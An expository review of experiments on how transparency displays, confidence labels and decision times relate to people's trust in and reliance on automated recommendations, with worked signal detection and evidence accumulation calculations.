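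But their trust in the agent may not have affected this, because the facts that explain a recommendation also help a person solve the mission. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A participant could cover up the recommendation, read about the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and pick whichever plan looks better. If a better display raised this participant's accuracy from 60% to 85%, the rates of correct acceptances and correct rejections would both rise by the same amount. By the review's definition, trust would be better calibrated, although the participant never considered whether to trust the agent.

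The real participants probably took some notice of the recommendation. With every display, they chose correctly more often when Plan A was right than when it was wrong, by about 20 percentage points with the first two displays and 8 with the third. But the missions with a wrong Plan A may just have been harder. An experimenter could check by giving another group the same facts about both plans without any recommendation. If that group's choices improved as much from the barest display to the fullest, the improvement could be explained without any change in trust.

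In a later experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two vehicles on 200 missions, half with a bare display and half with a fuller one. An agent recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. It erred by overlooking a factor such as rain or miscalculating its effect. The fuller display's graphs repeated these errors, but a careful participant could catch them by comparing the graphs with the map. With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations (*F*(1, 129) = 65.28, *p* < .001) but did not reject more of the incorrect ones (*F* < 1).

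That is what one would expect if accurate information in the display, rather than better-placed trust, had produced much of the gain in correct rejections in the IMPACT experiment. The comparison is inconclusive because the experiments also differed in layout, number of missions and agent reliability. It does show that greater transparency won't always raise both rates.

### Trust in analysis and trust in decisions

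Mercado and colleagues also measured trust directly, with a 16-item adaptation of the Jian questionnaire. It asked separately about four functions of the system: gathering information, analysing and displaying it, suggesting or making decisions, and carrying out actions. For example, participants rated how deceptive the system was when gathering information, and again when making decisions. The researchers examined only the ratings for analysis and for decisions, the two functions relevant to their experiment.

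Trust in the agent's analysis did not differ between displays, which the researchers had expected because the displayed information was always accurate. Trust in its decisions was higher with the most detailed display than with the least detailed, and the middle display did not differ reliably from either. A single score for the whole system could have obscured this difference between the two kinds of trust, so the adapted form is better suited to detecting what Lee and See call functional specificity.

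The rise in trust isn't evidence of better calibration, though, because the agent was wrong equally often with every display and the ratings can't show which level of trust suited an agent with 62.5% reliability.

The trust analysis also used only the ratings given after the first block, when each participant had seen just one display. It therefore compares different people, whereas the analysis of choices compares the same people across displays. This prevents opinions formed with an earlier display from affecting the trust ratings, but it means the analysis can't show whether the participants whose trust changed were the ones whose choices improved.

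### Three wrong plans per block

When a block has only three wrong plans, one lapse changes a participant's correct rejection rate by 33 percentage points. A participant who would reject two out of three wrong plans in the long run has a 30% chance of scoring 100% in such a block and a 26% chance of scoring 33% or less. A researcher could easily mistake the first result for excellent calibration and the second for overtrust.

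For such a person, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 27 points. With 25 wrong recommendations per display, as in the 2024 experiment, it would be about 9. This matters most to anyone who wants to identify people who accept bad advice, or to correlate each person's trust rating with their rejection rate. Random variation in the rejection rates would weaken the observed correlation even if the true relationship were strong.

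Averages over many participants are steadier than individual scores, so the differences between displays still count despite the small number of wrong plans. But the differences are small in absolute terms. The rise in correct rejections from 67% to 81% means that the average participant caught 0.4 more wrong plans out of three. The experiment also had only nine missions with a wrong Plan A. The researchers counterbalanced the missions among participants, which helps prevent one display from getting the easy ones, but nine other missions might still have produced different rates.

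Making more of the recommendations wrong would further lower the agent's already low reliability. The 2024 paper cites 70% as a threshold above which people are more likely to rely on automation, and the IMPACT agent fell below it. Running more missions avoids this but takes longer. The 2024 experiment needed 100 missions per display and lasted two hours, even with a simpler task.

### Reliability that never changed

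The IMPACT agent was wrong three times out of eight in every block, so the experiment can't show whether reliance changes with the agent's reliability. A participant could achieve high rates of both correct acceptance and correct rejection by studying the display, without knowing whether the agent is usually right.

Transparency may also have different effects at other levels of reliability. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the agent was. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. The team suspected that participants did not examine the display closely when they believed the agent was good. If so, the improvement in correct rejections with an agent that is wrong three times in eight may not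 carry over to one that is wrong once in twenty.

### The follow-up with 53 students

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar experiment with 53 students and a redesigned display, again with three wrong plans in every eight. Published descriptions of the displays differ. The article's abstract lists the levels as basic information, reasons, and reasons with uncertainty, as in the first experiment. The 2018 review and Barnes and colleagues describe a lowest level that already included reasons, a second that added projected outcomes and a third that added uncertainty. If the second description is correct, the follow-up tested the effect of showing uncertainty separately from projections, although the SAT model groups the two at level 3.

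Both rates were significantly higher with the display that gave the most information than with the one that gave the least. Barnes and colleagues write that correct rejections improved most clearly and proper use followed the same trend. Stowers and colleagues, too, describe this as better trust calibration. The objections to that interpretation also apply here, because this design also had one level of reliability and few wrong plans.

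The trust ratings make this interpretation harder to defend. In the first experiment, trust in the agent's decisions rose with transparency, but trust in its analysis did not. In the follow-up, trust in its analysis was highest when the display included uncertainty, but trust in its decisions was highest one level lower, without uncertainty. Participants made their best choices with a display that did not produce the most trust in the agent's decisions. This could still be good calibration, since people should perhaps trust an unreliable agent's decisions less once they learn what it is unsure of. But choices improved similarly in both experiments while the patterns of trust differed, so a researcher can't infer trust from choices.

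### Relying on the display and agreeing with the agent

A NATO paper that summarises the follow-up also reports a second study, with 26 participants in the analysis. The study varied transparency and the agent's wording, which was either critical or complimentary. As transparency increased, participants reported relying more on the transparency display but agreed less with the critical agent.

These results are compatible because the self-report measured reliance on the display, while agreement measured reliance on the recommendation. A participant can rely heavily on the display to study the agent's reasons, find a flaw in them, and reject the plan. Chen and colleagues' distinction between reliance and compliance fits this case well.

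The fall in agreement could mean that participants rejected more wrong plans, or that the critical wording led them to reject correct ones. A rating of how much they relied on the display can't show which happened.

### Decision times in the three planning tasks

Mercado and colleagues found no difference in decision time between their displays, and they presented this as a benefit without the usual delay. In the follow-up, participants took significantly longer with the most detailed display than with the least detailed one, which Stowers and colleagues attribute to the extra information participants had to process. The delay could also come partly from where participants had to look, because the layout had changed. The first interface conveyed the agent's reasons through text, a pie-shaped graphic and the vehicles on the map, while the second moved most of this information to a separate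 area below the map, with text and sliding bars.

In the 2024 experiment, transparency made decisions faster (*F*(1, 129) = 12.11, *p* < .001), though the researchers timed only the correct ones. A fuller display takes time to read but may save people time working out the answer themselves. Equal average decision times, as in the first IMPACT experiment, could mean that the display changed little about how people decided, or that it added about as much reading time as it saved.

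## Wrong acceptances and decision times in a convoy task

Someone who approves a bad plan may have studied it and misjudged it, or may have barely looked at it. Counting wrong approvals can't separate these two cases. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tried to separate them by also looking at how long people took to decide. They ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory with RoboLeader, an agent designed to help one person manage several robots.

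### Three kinds of score

Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles on three missions of about 30 minutes each. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and a commander sent messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Six times per mission, RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. Two of the six suggestions were wrong, so each participant received 12 right suggestions and 6 wrong ones in total. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions.

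The first experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw both, plus how many hours ago RoboLeader received the information.

The team scored wrong acceptances from 0 to 6 as a measure of complacency, by which they meant going along with the agent instead of thinking the decision through. They scored wrong rejections from 0 to 12 as a sign of low trust, poor awareness of the situation, or both. They used decision time to measure deliberation and expected it to rise as the messages gave people more to consider, so a short time with a fuller message would suggest that the person had not considered the added information. After the last mission, participants also rated their trust on 12 items, for a total between 12 and 84.

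### Fewer wrong acceptances and less trust

The agreement rates below are calculated from the two kinds of error, and the other figures are the published averages.

| Experiment 1 | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Wrong rejections (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
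| Agreement rate | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Trust score (12–84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

The group that saw only reasons made significantly fewer wrong acceptances than the group without reasons (*p* = .001) and the group that saw both reasons and the age of the information (*p* = .016). The groups did not differ reliably in wrong rejections. The reasons-only group made more correct decisions than the group without reasons, but the difference was just short of significant (*p* = .053). It did not differ significantly in correct decisions from the group that saw both.

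The group that caught the most errors also reported the least trust. Its trust score was significantly lower than the third group's (*p* = .029), but not significantly lower than the score of the group without reasons. The overall test across the three groups was not significant. Wright and colleagues suggest that reasons made people more critical of the agent, which lowered their trust and helped them catch its mistakes.

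Good decisions could also have caused the low trust. A participant who accepts a wrong suggestion may never notice the error, so the agent looks better to people who miss its errors. If participants assumed that their own choices were right, RoboLeader would have seemed right as often as they agreed with it, which was 80% of the time for the group without reasons, 67% for the group with reasons and 77% for the third group. The group with the lowest trust would then also have thought the agent least reliable, and its opinion would have been accurate. Participants rated their trust only once, after all the missions, so the experiment can't show which came first.

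### Was it complacency?

Participants varied widely around the average of 3.25 wrong acceptances. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of them were in the group without reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and fifteen of them had seen reasons. The group without reasons accepted 93% of the right suggestions and 54% of the wrong ones, whereas people who were guessing would have accepted both at about the same rate. Wright and colleagues nonetheless describe this group's performance as no better than chance, because half of its members accepted more than three of the six wrong suggestions.

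Accepting was also a sensible choice for anyone in doubt. The map showed nothing about the alternative route, and the researchers had told participants that this route was at least as safe as the original. A participant who had lost track of the commander's messages therefore risked little by taking the detour. This counts as complacency in the scoring, although the participant may have deliberately chosen the safer option.

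The third group's errors are harder to explain. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), the same team's analysis of eye movements and responses, concluded that people without reasons were probably complacent, whereas people with the most transparent display were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information. If so, wrong acceptances can't measure complacency in both groups.

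The workload data give little support to the idea that people were overwhelmed. The third group reported less time pressure and frustration than the group with reasons alone, though these differences were not significant after the team corrected for testing six aspects of workload. Pupil size and the number and length of fixations did not differ reliably between groups either, although only 12 people per group had complete eye data. A simpler possibility is that participants didn't know how to use the age of the information. The researchers had explained what it meant but not how to act on it, a limitation they acknowledge, so one person might discount a six-hour-old warning that another fully trusts.

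### When participants could see both routes

In the second experiment, 60 new participants saw hazards on the alternative route as well as the planned one. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, listing every hazard and the weight it had assigned to each (high, medium or low).

| Experiment 2 | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
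| Wrong rejections (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Agreement rate | 51% | 51% | 58% |
| Trust score (12–84) | 50.95 | 51.75 | 52.00 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, correct decisions or trust. The change between experiments was much larger, with wrong acceptances without reasons falling from 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.00 in this one (*p* < .001). Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency.

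But wrong rejections also rose sharply, and the increase was significant in all three groups. In the group without reasons, the rejection rate rose from 46% to 83% for wrong suggestions and from 7% to 31% for right ones. These participants caught more of the agent's errors partly because they rejected more suggestions overall. They made slightly fewer correct decisions than the same group in the first experiment, though the difference was not significant, and only about one more than if they had accepted every suggestion. Measuring only wrong acceptances would make it look as if complacency had been fixed, and would miss the increase in rejected good advice.

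Trust scores were also lower than in the first experiment, which is consistent with treating wrong rejections as a sign of distrust. But participants could now see a hazard on the detour, which gave them a reason to reject it whether or not they trusted RoboLeader.

The team could also check the complacency measure against the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to automation that participants filled in before the missions. If wrong acceptances come from complacency, people who score high on the scale should accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. In the second experiment, high scorers did catch fewer wrong suggestions (*p* = .008), but they also rejected more right ones (*p* = .010) and gave the agent lower ratings for usability and trust. That looks more like difficulty with the task than readiness to defer to the agent. People with a smaller working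 memory also accepted more wrong suggestions (*p* = .029). In the first experiment, questionnaire scores did not predict correct rejections.

### What a short decision time can mean

The averages below, in seconds, are for the six wrong suggestions. The number of people behind each average is in brackets.

| | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct rejections | 7.47 (14) | 7.49 (20) | 8.14 (18) |
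| Experiment 1, wrong acceptances | 8.04 (18) | 6.09 (11) | 7.90 (14) |
| Experiment 2, correct rejections | 10.84 (20) | 11.25 (20) | 12.52 (20) |
| Experiment 2, wrong acceptances | 12.17 (11) | 14.37 (12) | 12.39 (12) |

In the first experiment, wrong acceptances were quicker in the group with reasons than in the group without (*p* = .032). The group with reasons did not differ significantly from the third group (*p* = .087). Wright and colleagues say the short times could indicate complacency. By this measure, the group with reasons looks the most complacent, even though it made the fewest wrong acceptances.

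Elsewhere in the same report, the team interpret short decision times differently. For the task as a whole, they count short times as better performance. When the agent was right, they suggest that long times may mean lower trust. For the second experiment, they allow that a short time could mean an easier decision. All of these interpretations are plausible, so short times are hard to interpret. A participant who read the commander's message a minute earlier and has already settled on a route will answer quickly, and so will one who accepts everything.

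Long decision times are no easier to interpret. Timing began at the alert, so it included any delay while the participant finished with a camera feed and the time needed to read the message. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they chose. They could then think for as long as they liked or let their attention wander.

Another problem with the times for wrong acceptances is that they come only from people who made that mistake. Suppose that, without reasons, ten people take 10 seconds per decision and ten take 6, and that all twenty accept one wrong suggestion. The average time for a wrong acceptance is 8 seconds. If reasons help the ten slower people catch every error while the faster ten carry on as before, the average falls to 6 seconds although nobody has sped up. A similar change in who made the mistake could explain the drop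 from 8.04 to 6.09 seconds, since 18 people contributed to the first figure and only 11 to the second.

In the second experiment, the group given only reasons took longer over wrong acceptances than over correct rejections. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence of honest misjudgement, though the difference was not significant (*p* = .146). The third group's two times were almost equal, which they read as a possible sign of complacency. But a later table gives that group's average for wrong acceptances as 15.70 seconds instead of 12.39, with a standard deviation of 11.2 instead of 4.6, for the same number of people. The lower figures probably leave out or adjust a few very long times. With the higher figures, the third group was also slower when it was wrong, so the complacency reading depends on which table one uses.

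Two more tables give conflicting overall decision times for wrong suggestions in the first experiment. One gives about 3 to 4 seconds, which is impossible if correct rejections and wrong acceptances both took 6 to 8 seconds. The other gives 7.2 to 7.9 seconds, which must be more accurate.

### Separating speed from caution

Psychologists have a more systematic way to interpret response times. Evidence accumulation models assume that a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one answer has enough, and then responds. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review their use in simulations of air traffic control, driving and maritime surveillance. In one common version, the linear ballistic accumulator, each answer has its own running total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. If the winning total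 starts at *k*, grows at rate *v* and has threshold *b*, then

$$\text{response time} = t_0 + \frac{b - k}{v},$$

where $t_0$ is the time spent on taking in the display and pressing the key.

The rate reflects how quickly the person extracts useful information. The distance from start to threshold reflects caution, because a cautious person demands more evidence. If that distance is shorter for one answer than for the other, the person favors that answer before seeing any evidence.

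Suppose the total starts at 2, the threshold is 10 and the rate is 4 per second, so the person takes 2 seconds, apart from $t_0$. Doubling the rate to 8 cuts this to 1 second, and so does lowering the threshold to 6. Faster growth for the right answer also improves accuracy, whereas lower thresholds reduce it because the wrong answer is more likely to reach its threshold first by chance. Researchers can estimate which change took place by fitting the model to choices and the full distribution of response times, but not from the average response time alone.

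In the convoy task, a skilled participant might accumulate evidence for the right answer quickly, while one inclined to agree might need very little evidence to accept a suggestion. Both would accept good suggestions quickly, but only the second would accept bad ones just as quickly.

### How advice affected decisions about aircraft

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) applied such a model to automated advice in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. They had 8 seconds for each decision and worked alone on half of them. For the other half, an aid labelled the pair as a conflict or not, and was right 90% of the time. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy and penalised wrong acceptances nine times as heavily as wrong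 rejections, to discourage people from simply following the aid.

| | Accuracy | Time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 89% | about 2.0 s |
| Correct advice | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 s |

In the model, advice could speed up the accumulation of evidence for the answer it favoured (excitation) or slow it down for the other answer (inhibition). People could also change their thresholds. The difference between excitation and inhibition matters for complacency because strong excitation could push an answer over its threshold before the person had taken in anything about the aircraft. With inhibition alone, the favoured answer still needs evidence from the display.

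Strickland and colleagues found strong inhibition and only weak excitation, and thresholds hardly changed. Wrong advice therefore caused many more errors without making people noticeably less cautious. The convoy experiments' scoring would have counted those errors as complacency. People who correctly overruled the aid took longer because its advice had slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer they eventually gave, not because they were taking extra care.

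The participants who gained most from correct advice also lost most from wrong advice (*r* = .79). A person with many wrong acceptances may therefore just be someone who uses the aid more, whether its advice is right or wrong. Neither the gains nor the losses correlated significantly with trust ratings, but in a sample of 24, only a fairly strong correlation would be likely to reach significance.

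The heavy penalty for wrong acceptances may have discouraged excitation, and the aid was only about as accurate as the participants. A follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser but counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for an answer. Those who did this more also reported more trust. A model-based measure of reliance may therefore reveal a connection with trust that raw accuracy and response times did not show in the earlier study.

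### Could the models be used on transparency experiments?

Researchers could not fit such a model reliably to the convoy data. Each participant made 18 decisions, and only 6 of those involved wrong suggestions, whereas each person in the aircraft study received wrong advice 120 times. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that many human factors studies have too few observations.

The decisions may also take too long for the standard models, which assume one continuous build-up of evidence. Someone choosing a route might instead read the message, check the map and then recall what the commander said. Boag and colleagues report that the models fit decisions averaging 2 to 10 seconds well, and that in simulations they gave sensible results up to 7.4 seconds even when the assumption was false. Average decision times in the first convoy experiment were close to that limit, and those in the second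 were well beyond it.

In transparency experiments, a higher rate can mean that people are paying more attention or that the display gives them better information. Boag and colleagues treat the rate as a measure of attention only when the material stays the same, but these experiments change it on purpose. If a fuller display raised the rate, we could infer from the model that people were taking in useful evidence faster, but not that they were more attentive.

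For studies with too little data, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern that inhibition produces, in which correct advice improves accuracy, while wrong advice reduces it and slows people down. Finding this pattern requires a comparison with people working alone, which the convoy experiments can't provide because every mission included RoboLeader.

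## Discrimination and bias in decisions about automated advice

Researchers who lack the data for an evidence accumulation model can use signal detection theory, which needs only counts of how often an operator accepted or rejected right and wrong recommendations. From these counts, they can calculate separate scores for discrimination and for the operator's general tendency to accept recommendations. Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have reported both scores in a series of experiments on unmanned vehicles.

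### Calculating d′ and c

In a typical use of signal detection theory, an observer looks for a faint blip on a radar screen. The blip is the signal and everything else is noise. For automated advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats a correct recommendation as the signal. The hit rate *H* is then the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of incorrect recommendations that the operator accepts.

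The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an overall impression of how good it is, and that the operator accepts it if the impression is above some cutoff. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong recommendations look better than some right ones. In the standard version, both sets of impressions follow bell curves (normal distributions) with the same spread. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. Response bias, or *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then

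$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

To recover *d′* and *c* from the observed rates, researchers use *z*, the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. Applying *z* to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A *d′* of 0 means the operator accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. A negative *c* means the operator leans towards accepting.

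These are the scores for operators A and B, who both agreed with the agent 80% of the time:

| | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | .90 | .40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Operator B | .80 | .80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |

A and B both accepted 80 recommendations out of 100, so their agreement rates are the same, but their *d′* values differ. B also has the stronger leaning towards acceptance, since A accepted so many partly because so many were right. If only half of the recommendations had been right, A would have accepted 65% at these rates, and B would still have accepted 80%.

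A single accuracy score can hide a change in bias. Suppose A's *d′* stays at 1.53 but *c* falls from −0.51 to −0.80. A now accepts 94% of the right recommendations and 51% of the wrong ones, and makes 85 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 84. A's accuracy has risen slightly, but A is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and accepts about two more wrong ones per 100 decisions.

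### Unequal spread and perfect scores

If the two sets of impressions differ in spread, *d′* no longer measures discrimination alone. This could easily happen with advice, because some wrong plans contain an obvious blunder and others a subtle one, which makes impressions of wrong plans vary more. Suppose impressions of right plans average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and impressions of wrong plans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a cutoff at 1.5, the operator accepts 50% of the right plans and 16% of the wrong ones, and the formula gives a *d′* of 1.0. If the operator lowers the cutoff to 0, the rates become 93% and 50%, and *d′* rises to 1.5. The operator has only become more willing to accept advice, but appears to have become better at judging it. Researchers can't detect this problem from a single hit rate and false alarm rate.

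Another problem is that *z* is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, as when someone accepts none of the wrong recommendations or all of the right ones. The Australian team replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of recommendations of that kind. Another common correction adds 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total, whether or not the rate is 0 or 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones.

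The choice of correction matters a good deal when there are few trials. A participant who made no mistakes in a block like those in the IMPACT experiments, with five right plans and three wrong ones, would get a *d′* of 2.25 with the Australian team's correction and 2.53 with the other. Neither figure measures how good the participant really is. Researchers should say which correction they used and be wary of comparing *d′* between conditions with different numbers of trials.

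### More sensitivity and more agreement

In the 2024 experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, each participant judged 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations with each display, enough for fairly stable discrimination and bias scores. Participants had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether they and the agent had been correct. In a tenth of the missions where the agent chose the right vehicle, its calculations contained an error too small to change the answer. Participants therefore couldn't do well by rejecting the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

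About half of the participants also saw how confident the agent was. The figures below are for the 64 who did not. The agreement rate and the share of correct decisions are calculated from the published hit and correct rejection rates.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement rate | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 85% | 28% | 71% | 82% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
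| Fuller | 91% | 27% | 75% | 87% | 2.18 | −0.40 |

The published *d′* and *c* are averages of individual scores, so they differ slightly from what the formulas give for the average rates. Across all 131 participants, the fuller display raised *d′* (*F*(1, 129) = 24.53, *p* < .001) and strengthened the leaning towards agreement (*F*(1, 129) = 28.62, *p* < .001). One table in the original article swapped the overall hit rates for the two displays, which made it look as if the fuller display led people to reject more good advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), in *Correction*, give the correct rates, 86% for the bare display and 91% for the fuller one.

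The researchers interpret the fall in *c* as a greater bias towards agreeing with the agent, and worry that people don't always examine the extra information closely enough to catch errors. But the fall in *c* and the rise in *d′* are largely one finding. If *z*(*H*) rises by some amount while *F* stays the same, the formulas imply that *d′* rises by that amount and *c* falls by half of it. Here *d′* rose by 0.39 and *c* fell by 0.17, close to half as much.

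People may well have become more inclined to agree, while getting just enough better at spotting errors to keep wrong acceptances level. Or the fuller display may have made right recommendations more convincing without making wrong ones more convincing. In that case, participants could have kept the same standard for accepting advice and *c* would still have fallen, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations, and that midpoint moves when right ones become more convincing. The theory specifies only relative positions, so *d′* and *c* can't distinguish these explanations.

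A negative *c* does not mean that people agreed too much, since some bias towards agreement makes sense when the agent is usually right. With the fuller display, participants agreed with the agent on 75% of missions, which is exactly how often it was right, but they still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations.

As with the two rates in the IMPACT experiments, a high *d′* may partly reflect skill at the task rather than at judging advice. In 20 practice missions without an agent, these 64 participants chose correctly 84% of the time. If they were equally accurate whichever vehicle was better, that corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.0, slightly higher than they achieved with advice and the bare display. Their decisions with the agent were faster, taking about 12 seconds instead of 14, but no better.

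*Beyond AI advice* estimated acceptance of advice in data that lacked participants' own initial answers. To isolate the response to advice, it measured how far advised people's decisions shifted from those of an unadvised group, and divided that shift by the largest shift possible.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), separated the effect of the display's information from the effect of the recommendation by giving some participants the information alone. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although people seemed to scrutinise the information more without one. Gegoff and colleagues had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation, because people would have to depend on it. The result counts against the idea that a fuller display simply helps people solve the mission for themselves. People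 may find it easier to check a proposed answer than to work one out from the same facts.

Other experiments have had different results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that, in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency increased the bias towards agreeing with the advice but lowered correct rejections and *d′*. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually makes decisions about advice more accurate, but that some studies found no benefit.

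### Confidence information for each recommendation

The other 67 participants in the 2024 experiment saw each recommendation labeled as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these meant the agent was 90% and 60% confident. The labels were accurate, since for each display, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were right. The researchers assigned the labels at random within these proportions, so missions labeled "somewhat confident" were not inherently harder.

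| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 26% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 36% | 1.80 | −0.53 |
| No label (the other group) | 88% | 27% | 1.99 | −0.31 |

When the agent was labeled highly confident, participants accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong (*p* < .001 for each), decided faster, and reported less workload. Their bias toward accepting advice differed between the two labels (*F*(1, 66) = 58.10, *p* < .001), but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d′*) did not differ reliably (*p* = .29).

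Yet the group with labels did no better overall than the group without them. Its average *d′* across both displays was 1.98, compared with 1.99, and its average *c* was −0.33, compared with −0.31. The labels made people more willing to agree on half of the missions and less willing on the other half, and these changes roughly cancelled out. An experimenter who compared only the group averages would have concluded that people ignored the labels.

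The labels did contain useful information. Someone who ignored the missions and accepted only the highly confident recommendations would have accepted 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, for a *d′* of 1.10. Combining the labels with one's own judgement should therefore have helped at least a little. The comparison between groups was too imprecise to rule out a small benefit, because individual *d′* scores varied so much that the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±0.3. The comparison between labels was more precise because the same people saw both.

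Comparing agreement rates would also overstate the effect of the labels. People who saw labels agreed with about 63% of the somewhat confident recommendations, which were 60% reliable, and 86% of the highly confident ones, which were 90% reliable. This close match looks like excellent resolution, but most of the rise in agreement would have happened without labels. Applying the rates of the group without labels to the same two sets of recommendations gives 64% and 82%, because people who can partly tell good advice from bad agree more often when more of the advice is good.

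The labels also allow a rough check on the equal-variance assumption. If unequal spread made *d′* rise whenever people became more willing to agree, *d′* should have been higher for highly confident recommendations. It was slightly lower, even though *c* differed more between confidence labels than between the two displays. That makes it less likely that the fuller display's gain in *d′* came only from greater willingness to agree. The check isn't conclusive, because people may have studied the highly confident recommendations less carefully, which would have lowered *d′*.

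The correction for perfect scores also complicates the comparison. With each display, only 5 of the highly confident recommendations were wrong, compared with 20 of the somewhat confident ones. A participant who rejected every wrong recommendation would get a corrected false alarm rate of 10% for the high label and 2.5% for the low one. This difference would make *c* 0.34 lower for the high label even if behaviour did not change. The acceptance rates, which need no correction, show that the change in leaning was real, but its size in *c* is less certain.

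Confidence information did help in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, where pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice when they saw the system's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. According to the 2024 article, that system was right just 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. In the Australian task, the same strategy would have meant rejecting advice that was right 60% of the time. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) also found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside recommendations.

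### Letting operators choose the display

People might read the extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The task was nearly the same, but the agent was right 80% of the time. Each participant completed 50 missions with the bare display, 50 with the fuller one, and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

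In the first experiment, participants previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before seeing any advice. They chose the fuller display on 39% of missions, but individuals varied widely: 12 never chose it and 4 always did. Missions on which they chose it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for those on which they kept the bare display. Mistakes on some missions cost participants more of their bonus, but this did not affect their choices, even though the same incentive had led people to check advice more often in an earlier experiment by Loft and colleagues.

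| Experiment 1 | Right advice accepted | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Bare display | 88% | −0.30 |
| Fuller display | 92% | −0.48 |
| Participant's choice | 91% | −0.42 |

Participants accepted more good advice when they had the fuller display or could choose their display than when they had the bare one, but they were also more inclined to agree with advice in general. Sensitivity (*d′*) did not differ between the three conditions (*F* < 1). The first column alone would suggest that people used the advice better, but there is no evidence that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

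The second experiment dropped the preview and presented each display in a separate block, as in the team's earlier work. Participants chose the fuller display on 43% of missions; 21 never chose it and 12 always did. They again accepted correct advice more often with the fuller display than with the bare one, and made correct decisions faster. The difference in *d′* across all three conditions was not significant (*p* = .07). When participants could choose, their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display, but they reported more trust than with the bare display (*p* = .03).

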